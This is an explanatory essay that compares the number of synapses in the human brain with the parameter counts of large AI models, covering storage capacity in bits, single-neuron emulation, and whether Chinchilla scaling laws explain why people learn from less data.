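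Counts of Purkinje cells differ by a factor of two. *On the number of Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum* (1989) gives an average of 14.8 million for four elderly women, while *Purkinje cell number and size, comparison of human and rat cerebella* (Andersen and Korbo, 1993) gives 30.5 million for five brains. Multiplying the lower cell count by the lower spine count gives about 5 trillion synapses, and multiplying 30.5 million cells by 600,000 spines per cell gives about 18 trillion. Even 5 trillion could be too many, because Masoli and colleagues list several human reconstructions with only about 10,000 micrometres of branches and one spine per micrometre, although some of these probably missed the thinnest branches.

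The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 3–11% as many synapses as the neocortex. Adding its 5 to 18 trillion synapses to those of an average neocortex gives 1.5 to 1.65 × 10¹⁴. The hippocampus, striatum, brainstem and other regions add an unknown number, so 1.5 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable round number for the whole brain but probably a little low.

### Why published totals differ

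Many published synapse totals come from multiplying mismatched figures. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noticed that Wikipedia had applied 7,000 synapses per neuron to the whole brain, although its source gave that figure only for the neocortex. Multiplying it by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, about four times too many, because the calculation assumes that every granule cell has thousands of inputs.

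BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities hosted at Harvard, has two different estimates of the number of synapses in the cortex. *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, based on 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. *Number of synapses in cortex* gives 3.6 × 10¹⁴, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but according to a note in the entry, this figure does not appear in the paper cited as its source. The note also mentions a total of 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, which matches 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each.

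Some writers also halve the total. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, for example, multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron and then divides by two, because each synapse joins two neurons. Halving is correct if the number per neuron includes both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes on other cells. But Tang and colleagues got their figure of 6,940 synapses per neuron by dividing all the synapses by all the neurons, so halving the product would discard half of the synapses they found. AI Impacts lists a low estimate of 60 trillion synapses for the cerebral cortex. The electron-microscope count is better evidence than these estimates made by multiplication, though it comes from a small sample of five brains.

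### From infancy to adulthood

A newborn's neocortex has about 20 billion neurons, roughly as many as an adult's. The cerebellum is much less complete. Walløe and colleagues report that each half has about 5.9 billion granule cells at one month and 37.6 billion at ten or eleven months, and that about 85% of these cells form after birth.

Synapses follow a different course. The brain first makes too many and then removes some, a process called pruning. In 1979, the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher published counts of synapses in the frontal cortex of people who had died at different ages. Newborns had about the same synaptic density as adults. Density peaked between ages one and two, at about 50% above the adult level, and fell until about 16. In the primary visual cortex, Huttenlocher and colleagues later found a peak at about eight months, followed by a loss of about 40% by age 11. In 2011,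 Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues reported that dendritic spines in part of the prefrontal cortex were two to three times as dense in childhood as in adulthood, and that pruning there continued through the twenties.

Synapse density can fall without any loss of synapses, because the cortex grows during childhood and the same synapses then occupy more space. The visual cortex reaches its full volume at about four months, so later falls in density there reflect a loss of synapses. If every area lost 40% of its synapses, as the visual cortex does, the cortex would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses at its peak. Different areas peak at different ages, so the total at any one time is probably lower. The men in Tang and colleagues' study were also young enough that pruning may not have finished.

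An artificial network usually has the same number of parameters throughout training, although engineers sometimes remove weights afterwards. But a toddler has more synapses than an adult and is learning a great deal, so a comparison with a model in training could justify using a number up to two-thirds higher than the adult count.

### How large are current models?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can count them. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Developers of the leading closed models generally keep the number secret. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but it withheld the size of GPT-4 in 2023.

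Estimates for closed models are much less certain. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters but gives no source. Other commentators put Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10 trillion, based on rumours. The companies have confirmed neither figure. Outsiders can try to infer a model's size from its speed and price, but these also depend on the hardware, the company's profit margin and how many parameters the model uses at a time.

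Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores process it. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 256 such experts in most layers. The router chooses eight of them, and one further expert processes every token. About 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token.

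The number of active parameters largely determines how much calculation each token takes, while the total number determines how much the model can store. The total is the better match for the brain's synapse count, which also includes synapses that are inactive at any given moment. Granule cells, for instance, are usually active only briefly after a stimulus. Dividing all the brain's synapses by Kimi K2's active parameters would give a ratio of about 4,700 instead of 150, but it would compare everything the brain can store with what the model uses for one token.

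Cars are a special case because the model has to run on the vehicle. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion four-bit parameters if it held nothing else. The table shows how many synapses the brain has for each model parameter, assuming the brain has 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

| System | Total parameters | Basis | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's onboard computer | at most 32 billion | memory limit | at least 4,700 |
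| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | published | 860 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | published | 220 |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | published | 150 |
| Leading closed model, lower estimate | 5 trillion | unconfirmed | 30 |
| Leading closed model, higher estimate | 10 trillion | unconfirmed | 15 |

If the estimates for closed models are roughly right, the ratio of the brain's adjustable parameters to a large model's has fallen from about 860 to between 15 and 30 in six years. The uncertainty about the models is now larger than the variation among the measured brains. The two estimates for closed models differ by a factor of two, while Tang and colleagues' highest count was about 1.5 times their lowest.

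### Which part of the brain is the fair comparison?

A language model does not have to control a body, so comparing it with the whole brain exaggerates the gap. The AI researcher Beren Millidge instead compared particular brain regions with models that perform similar tasks. Millidge estimated that vision takes up about 30% of the human cortex and hearing about 7%. For language, Millidge used Broca's and Wernicke's areas, long associated with producing and understanding speech. They cover about three of the roughly 50 areas on a standard map of the cortex, or 6%.

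Millidge assumed 16 billion cortical neurons with 1,000 synapses each and estimated that the language areas have 400 to 700 billion synapses, although 6% of the total would be nearly a trillion. The estimate was close to the 540 billion parameters of Google's PaLM, then one of the largest language models, and Millidge took this as a sign that synapses and parameters might be roughly equivalent. But 1,000 synapses per neuron is only about a seventh of what Tang and colleagues found. Using 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the neocortex raises the estimates considerably.

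| Function | Share of cortex | Synapses | Artificial system | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6% | 9 trillion | Closed language model, 5–10 trillion | 0.9–1.8 |
| Hearing | 7% | 10.5 trillion | OpenAI's Whisper, 1.55 billion | 6,800 |
| Vision | 30% | 45 trillion | Car's onboard computer, at most 32 billion | at least 1,400 |

By these numbers, the largest language models are reaching the size of the brain's language areas about now, several years after PaLM. The date shifted only because this estimate uses a measured number of synapses, so the match with PaLM was weak evidence that a synapse is equivalent to a parameter.

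Comparing a language model with only two small brain regions also leaves out much of what the model does. Current models write software, prove theorems and recall facts from thousands of subjects, and people use much more of the brain for these tasks. The frontal and temporal lobes, which contain the classical language areas, have about 95 trillion synapses in Tang and colleagues' data, or 10 to 19 times the estimated size of a leading closed model. This ratio probably overstates the brain's advantage, because these lobes also control movement, process sounds and recognise faces. On the other hand, a large model has to store dozens of languages and far more facts than any person knows.

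Many leading models now accept images and sound as well as text. The brain areas for language, hearing and vision together make up 43% of the neocortex and have about 65 trillion synapses, 6 to 13 times the number of parameters in a closed model. For a model that accepts text, images and sound, these areas are probably a better comparison than the language areas alone or the whole brain, although they leave out the regions people use for planning and reasoning.

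The ratio of synapses to parameters can be a poor guide to performance. Whisper converts speech to text about as accurately as people do in many conditions, with thousands of times fewer parameters than the auditory cortex has synapses. But the auditory cortex also helps to locate sounds, recognise voices and follow music, and a child learns to understand speech from far less audio than the 680,000 hours used to train Whisper, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the brain uses its synapses inefficiently.

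The visual cortex cannot share weights across the visual field as a convolutional network does, so some of its 45 trillion synapses repeat work that a network could do with a single set of weights. A driver also uses brain regions for attention, movement and judging what other people will do, so counting only the visual cortex leaves out part of what the brain does when driving. The car's model is smaller than the relevant parts of the brain on any reasonable count, but the ratio depends heavily on which regions are included.

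## Is one synapse worth one parameter?

Dividing the number of synapses in the brain by the number of parameters in a model treats the two as equivalent. But a synapse could do more computation than a parameter and store less information, or the reverse. Researchers have measured how many bits synapses and parameters can each store. For computation, the best-known evidence comes from an attempt to imitate one neuron with an artificial network.

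### How many strengths can a synapse have?

A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 values. A synapse has no fixed number format, so researchers have to work out how precisely the brain sets its strength. The more two synapses with the same history differ in strength, the more of the variation between synapses is noise, and the less information a synapse's strength can carry.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus that experience the same activity. These pairs occur where an axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals. The researchers reconstructed a block of tissue 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres from electron-microscope images. They then measured the volume of the head of each spine, the small protrusion on a dendrite where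 a synapse forms. This volume is strongly correlated with the strength of the synapse.

In 17 pairs, seven of them from two other rats, the two heads were almost the same size. Random pairs from the same tissue would match this closely only about once in 5,000 attempts. The standard deviation within a typical pair was 8.3% of the mean, while the largest heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time. By this standard, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one before, so the number of sizes is

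log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26,

and log₂(26) is 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

The same group revised the method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted 288 spine heads into bins as wide as the typical variation within a pair, which they now put at 12%. They needed 24 bins, with a standard error of about five. If all 24 sizes were equally common, the capacity would be 4.59 bits, but some were more common, which reduced it to 4.1 bits.

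Other synapses seem to store less. Samavat et al. (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)*, found only five sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Half an hour after the researchers induced a lasting strengthening of synapses there, they found ten sizes, or 3 bits. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used published measurements from several mammals, including humans, and estimated an average of 2–3 bits in a spine's volume or surface area and 4–5 bits in its length. But length is probably a poor guide to strength, because the length of the spine's neck matched poorly in Bartol and colleagues' pairs.

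If each synapse stores 2 to 4.7 bits, 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 3 to 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 38 to 88 terabytes. This estimate assumes that the rest of the human brain resembles the tissue in these studies, which measured spines, mostly in the cortex and hippocampus. Many inhibitory synapses are not on spines.

### How many bits does a model store per parameter?

To measure how much a model has stored, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used invented biographies of up to 20 million people. The researchers chose each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random, so a model could not guess them. Together with a choice of pronoun, these details come to about 48 bits per person. They trained models on the biographies and calculated the smallest number of bits that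 could account for each model's accuracy.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape, when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, they stored 1 bit per parameter. The measure covers usable knowledge, not just memorised sentences, because models with this knowledge can answer questions such as when a person was born.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised a sequence assigns it a higher probability, which a compression program can use to encode the sequence in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored. As the researchers added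 sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The largest models in this experiment had only 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a trillion-parameter model extrapolates a long way. Results from 2026 vary. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2.00 bits per parameter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train on top of an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter when small transformers memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two main results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

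At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could store 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes. This estimate also roughly holds for mixture-of-experts models. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size, although it used 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

By these figures, the brain could store between 80 and 350 times as much as the model, a range that includes the ratio of 150 found by counting synapses and parameters. But the synapse studies count the states a synapse can be in, whereas the model studies measure how much information researchers could recover after training. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an observer with direct access to every synapse could read all the information in the synapses' states.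 The brain has to retrieve that information through the firing of neurons, and may recover much less of it.

A fairer comparison counts the possible states of both synapses and weights. Allen-Zhu and Li could reduce weights to 8 bits without losing stored knowledge, but at 4 bits the capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. A useful weight therefore needs between 4 and 8 bits. At 8 bits per weight, the brain's advantage is only 40 to 90 times. If the brain also uses about a quarter of what its synapses could hold, as these models do, the ratio for usable storage is the same.

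Both calculations also assume that the total information stored is the sum of what each synapse stores, which may be wrong. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* analysed a simple memory network mathematically and found synergy between synapses, meaning that a group of synapses can hold information that the individual synapses do not.

### How much do people actually remember?

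A brain could have a huge capacity and use little of it. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated how much an adult has learned and kept, partly from how fast people take in information and lose it from long-term memory. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes another of his methods, which treats each remembered picture as a random code. If the codes were short, new pictures would often match a stored one by chance, and people would wrongly recognise them. People's accuracy implied 10 to 14 bits per picture.

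All of Landauer's methods gave around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. That is about 150,000 synapses for every bit remembered. Landauer speculated that this large surplus makes human recall so flexible and creative. Alternatively, many synapses may store things his methods could not easily measure, such as how to ride a bicycle or tell two similar voices apart.

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information an adult stores about English. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms, each needing about 10 bits to record how it sounds, or 400,000 bits in total. For meaning, they treated each word as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions and allowed one bit per dimension, which gives 12 million bits. Grammar needs only about 700 bits. The total is roughly 12.5 million bits, or nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years.

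The estimate for meaning is by far the largest part and the least certain, which is why the total could be anywhere from 0.8 to 41 million bits. The low figure applies if people are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with each. Picking out one of the 40,000! possible matchings takes log₂(40,000!) bits, or about 554,000. Innate concepts would therefore reduce what a child has to learn about word meanings to about a twentieth of the best guess.

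At 2 bits per parameter, a network with about six million parameters could store 12.5 million bits. Language models that use English as well as an adult are far larger, but they also store many facts about the world and need circuits for using the stored information. These estimates of linguistic knowledge leave out both the facts and the circuits.

A trillion-parameter model could hold 2,000 to 3,600 times Landauer's estimate for a person, although it probably doesn't use its full capacity for facts. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, useful facts appeared 100 times each, but seven-eighths of the training data was junk. The model stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Even at that rate, about 0.05 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters would hold 50 times Landauer's estimate. Large models probably remember many more facts than any individual person,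 despite having fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

### Is one neuron a small network?

Real neurons can do more than artificial units because inputs interact within the dendrites before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much more. They fed random signals into the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated neuron's voltage and firing, millisecond by millisecond.

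The researchers first tested the method on a simpler simulated neuron that just adds its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it very well. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate the detailed neuron. A convolutional network whose filters slide along time succeeded, but it needed seven layers with 128 channels each. It accounted for about 95% of the variation in voltage on signals not used in training. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the network's size at 600 to 900 ordinary artificial units per neuron.

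Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that pass more current when the surrounding membrane is already active, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the neuron. Four hidden units were enough to imitate a single branch with nine synapses and working NMDA receptors.

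The seven-layer network has at least 6 × 128 × 128, or about 98,000, weights between its layers. An average neocortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses, so the network uses at least 14 of these weights per synapse. These weights do not add to what the neuron can learn, because the deeper layers represent fixed properties of the cell. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that only the network's input weights correspond to synapses that experience can change. The result may therefore make a synapse worth more than one parameter for computation, but not for storage.

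Even for computation, 14 may be far too high. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, since they tried only two kinds of architecture and training might have missed a smaller solution. They also did not measure how many real neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. Imitation can be inefficient in both directions. A person with 86 billion neurons needs several seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers, which a computer chip can do with very few components, but this doesn't mean that each component is worth billions of neurons. And a network that imitates a million neurons together might be much less than a million times the size of one that imitates a single neuron.

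Another objection is that much of what the network had to reproduce may do nothing useful. Byrnes compares a neuron to a transistor. Engineers may use a model with 22 parameters to describe a transistor's physics, but in a digital computer the transistor only has to be on or off. The experiment tested how closely a network could copy the neuron's response to random input, not what the neuron contributes to seeing or remembering. As a more direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues suggest using the artificial copy to teach the simulated neuron a real task, such as classifying handwritten digits. If single neurons could learn such tasks, it would be easier to believe that the brain uses their complexity.

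### Reuse, wiring, noise and turnover

The visual cortex cannot reuse one filter across the visual field, so a raw synapse count exaggerates the number of independent parameters in the brain. Correcting for this narrows the gap only a little, since even leaving out vision altogether, about 30% of the cortex, would reduce the ratio from 150 to about 105. Language needs no similar correction, because a person uses the same brain areas for every word, just as a model uses the same weights for every token.

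The pattern of connections can widen the gap. In a typical artificial layer, every permitted connection has a weight, so the existence of a connection carries no information. A neuron connects to only a small fraction of the cells within reach, and it can lose one synapse and grow another elsewhere. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats the location of synapses as a second form of storage. A synapse that could have formed on any of 1,000 targets holds up to log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, in its location, at least twice as much as in its strength. This is a generous upper limit, because development places many synapses by rule and nobody knows how freely experience can move them in an adult.

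Noise works in the brain's disfavour. A synapse often fails to release any transmitter when a signal arrives, so a single signal cannot convey its strength precisely. Bartol and colleagues calculated how long a synapse would have to average its activity to reach the precision they observed. If it released transmitter for only one spike in ten, it would need about 1,300 spikes, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. An artificial weight applies its full precision every time. For quick decisions, then, a synapse may be worth much less than 4.7 bits, unless the brain averages over many synapses at once. (Bartol and colleagues suggest that the noise may also be useful, because engineers sometimes switch off random units during training to prevent overfitting.)

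Synapses also form and disappear. Small spines can vanish within days, while large ones can last for months or years. Karbowski and Urban think that populations of synapses store long-term memories, and that losing any one synapse makes little difference. As evidence, they show that the distribution of spine sizes in the human hippocampus hardly changes between the ages of 2 and 71. This is weak evidence, because the distribution would look the same if the spines swapped sizes at random and every memory was lost. If a memory needs many copies to survive turnover, the brain can store less over the long term than its synapse count suggests, which narrows the gap between it and artificial networks.

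New learning can overwrite old memories even when the synapses survive. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, showed that this happens automatically when synapses have only a few possible strengths. But they calculated that, with roughly as many synapses per neuron as real brains have, these synapses can store about as much as synapses whose strength can take any value.

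Neurons have other adjustable properties, such as how easily they fire, but these widen the gap only slightly. Millidge supposes that each neuron has five, which would add 430 billion values for the whole brain, or about 0.3% of its synapse count. A synapse may also have more than one adjustable property. Bartol and colleagues found that the width of the spine's neck matched closely within pairs, though it was only weakly related to the size of the head. If neck width carries separate information, a synapse could hold more than 4.7 bits, but they did not estimate how much more.

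### The gap under each way of counting

The table compares a brain that has 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses with a model that has a trillion parameters.

| What is counted | Brain | Model | Brain ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses and parameters | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹² | 150 |
| States of synapses and of 8-bit weights | 3–7 × 10¹⁴ bits | 8 × 10¹² bits | 40–90 |
| States of synapses, and what a model can recall | 3–7 × 10¹⁴ bits | 2–3.6 × 10¹² bits | 80–350 |
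| The same, with 10 bits for each synapse's location | 1.8–2.2 × 10¹⁵ bits | 2–3.6 × 10¹² bits | 500–1,100 |
| Computation, with 1–14 weights per synapse | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 150–2,000 |
| Remembered information | about 10⁹ bits | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 3.6 × 10¹² bits | 0.0003–0.02 |

If the leading closed models have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed estimates suggest, every ratio is five to ten times smaller.

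Excluding remembered information, the ratios range from 40 to about 2,000. Counting one synapse as one parameter could therefore make the brain look anywhere from about four times too large to 14 times too small. The low end of this range of ratios is more plausible, because the highest ratios require either that experience determines the location of every synapse or that the brain fully uses the complexity of its dendrites, and there is little evidence for either.

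## Does the brain's size explain why people learn from less data?

A person learns to speak, reason and do a job from a few hundred million words at most. Leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers call this a difference in sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. One possible explanation is the brain's size. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same loss, and if each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain is roughly 15 to 150 times larger than a large model.

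The pressure towards larger size may also have been stronger in evolution than in engineering. Engineers with a fixed amount of computing power must choose between a larger model and more training data. An animal's lifespan limits its data whatever the size of its brain, so extra synapses may have been the easier way to improve learning.

### How large is the gap in language?

In June 2026, Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The estimate is probably high. Frank (2023) gives a million words a month as a soft upper limit on the language a child receives from other people, which comes to 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by age 20.

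Patel puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Among open models with published totals, DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. Those totals are 74,000 and 180,000 times Patel's estimate of the language an adult has received. A model trained on 200 trillion tokens would have received a million times as much as the adult.

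### How much do the senses add?

Children also see, hear and touch things, which a count of words leaves out. In lecture slides from 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a child receives in four years. He multiplied two million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second and by 16,000 waking hours:

2 × 10⁶ × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

Ten trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this estimate a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data as a language model.

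LeCun's figure for each fibre is probably about eight times too high. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina, which has about a million output fibres, sends around 10 million bits per second. That is 10 bits per second for each fibre, instead of 10 bytes. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites similar average rates of 13 and 21 bits per second for two groups of guinea-pig cells. The two eyes also see much the same scene. If the second eye adds 20% to the information from the first, the total is 12 million bits per second, or about 9 × 10¹³ bytes by age four. This is close to the figure LeCun now uses, which The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports as about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly equal to all the text on the internet.

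The corrected figure measures the information that leaves the eye, but much less may reach the cortex. *The restless brain* gives only 10⁶ bits per second for the optic nerve and 10⁴ for the layer of the visual cortex that receives its signals. The table multiplies each estimate by the roughly 200 million seconds a person has been awake by age 12. It compares the totals with 40 trillion tokens of text, which hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, assuming four bits per token.

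| Estimate of visual input | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Visual data ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 slides | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits | 200 |
| Optic nerve, 10 bits per fibre | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 15 |
| Optic nerve, lower estimate | 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1.3 |
| Input layer of visual cortex | 10⁴ | 2 × 10¹² bits | 0.01 |

A child may therefore receive far more data than a language model or far less, depending on where one measures it. Raw bits are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is usually much like the next. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) points out that a network can represent an image with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel converts all of a person's sensory experience into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still be at least a few hundred times less data than a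 language model receives.

Explanations that rely on sensory data have trouble accounting for people born blind. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain, yet people who have never seen are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. He says the same of deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading receive far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because a child in a signing family also receives language all day. Blind children still learn from touch, movement and sound, so their intelligence does not show that text alone would be enough. But if intelligence depended on the quantity of sensory data, losing nearly all of it should do much more harm.

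### What would a larger network save?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and its amount of training data. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their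 results.

Parameters and data contribute separately to the loss, so extra parameters can only remove the second term. Patel uses this to argue that size cannot explain human sample efficiency. His argument starts from a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for its computing budget. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D, so at the optimum, adding 1% to the parameters and removing 1% of the data should leave the loss unchanged. This requires

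α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The parameter term is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. With infinite parameters, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss returns to where it was. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10. Even an infinitely large network would need about an eighth of the original data, whereas people seem to need less than a ten-thousandth.

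In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced errors in the original constants to rounding and a fitting procedure that stopped too early. They recovered 245 of the data points from a published graph, excluded five outliers and refitted the law, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the saving is about 7.1.

Fits to other models allow a further check. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the same law to models with up to 600 million parameters in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) used two larger sets of models, one from another group and one of their own. They also proposed a coupled law, which raises the sum of the parameter and data terms to a power k. This does not change the formula for the saving, because the best balance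 between the two terms does not depend on k.

| Fitted law | α | β | Data saved by infinite parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla constants | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected Chinchilla constants | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Models up to 600 million parameters | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |
| Other group's models, standard law | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Other group's models, coupled law | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
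| Meta's own models, standard law | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Meta's own models, coupled law | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel's figure of about 10 is therefore reasonable for a compute-optimal model. But developers often train small models on much more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. These models would benefit much more from extra parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the Chinchilla law implies that infinite parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 55 with the original constants and about 170 with the corrected ones.

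The size explanation is more plausible for self-driving cars, whose models have to fit on a small onboard computer. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. By 2026, Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. If driving follows a scaling law similar to the one for text, a small model soon reaches a point where no amount of extra data would let it match a larger one. But Tesla does not necessarily train on every mile, and nobody has shown that constants fitted to text apply to driving.

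### Putting a brain into the formula

The Chinchilla law can also give a rough prediction for a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, trained on as many words as a person receives. The table compares this network with a 5-trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Five trillion is the unconfirmed lower estimate of the parameter count of a leading closed model.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
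|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| 5 trillion | 200 million | 3.66 | 3.75 |
| 150 trillion | 200 million | 3.64 | 3.74 |
| Infinite | 200 million | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The original constants give losses of 1.79 and 3.64. A model with a loss of 1.79 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. For a loss of 3.64, the number is about 38. With 200 million tokens, multiplying the parameters by 30 lowers the predicted loss by only 0.01. Hoffmann and colleagues' smallest models had about 70 million parameters, and the law predicts that even one of these, trained on 5 billion tokens, would have a lower loss than the brain-sized network. To match the 5-trillion-parameter model, the brain-sized network would need between 6 and 9 trillion tokens, or at least 30,000 lifetimes of language.

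This calculation extends the law far beyond the data used to fit it. The models in the original study had at most about 16 billion parameters and trained on at least 5 billion tokens. The brain-sized network has over 9,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these models and 1/25 as many tokens as the smallest dataset. It has about 750,000 parameters for every token, whereas the usual compute-optimal rule is 20 tokens for every parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the original guidance holds up well, but only for models with a sensible balance of parameters and data.

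The available evidence suggests that the law may be too optimistic about very large networks with little data. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar computing budgets. Videau and colleagues found that parameters and data help each other, so extra parameters are worth less when data are scarce. (This interaction was much weaker in the original Chinchilla data.)

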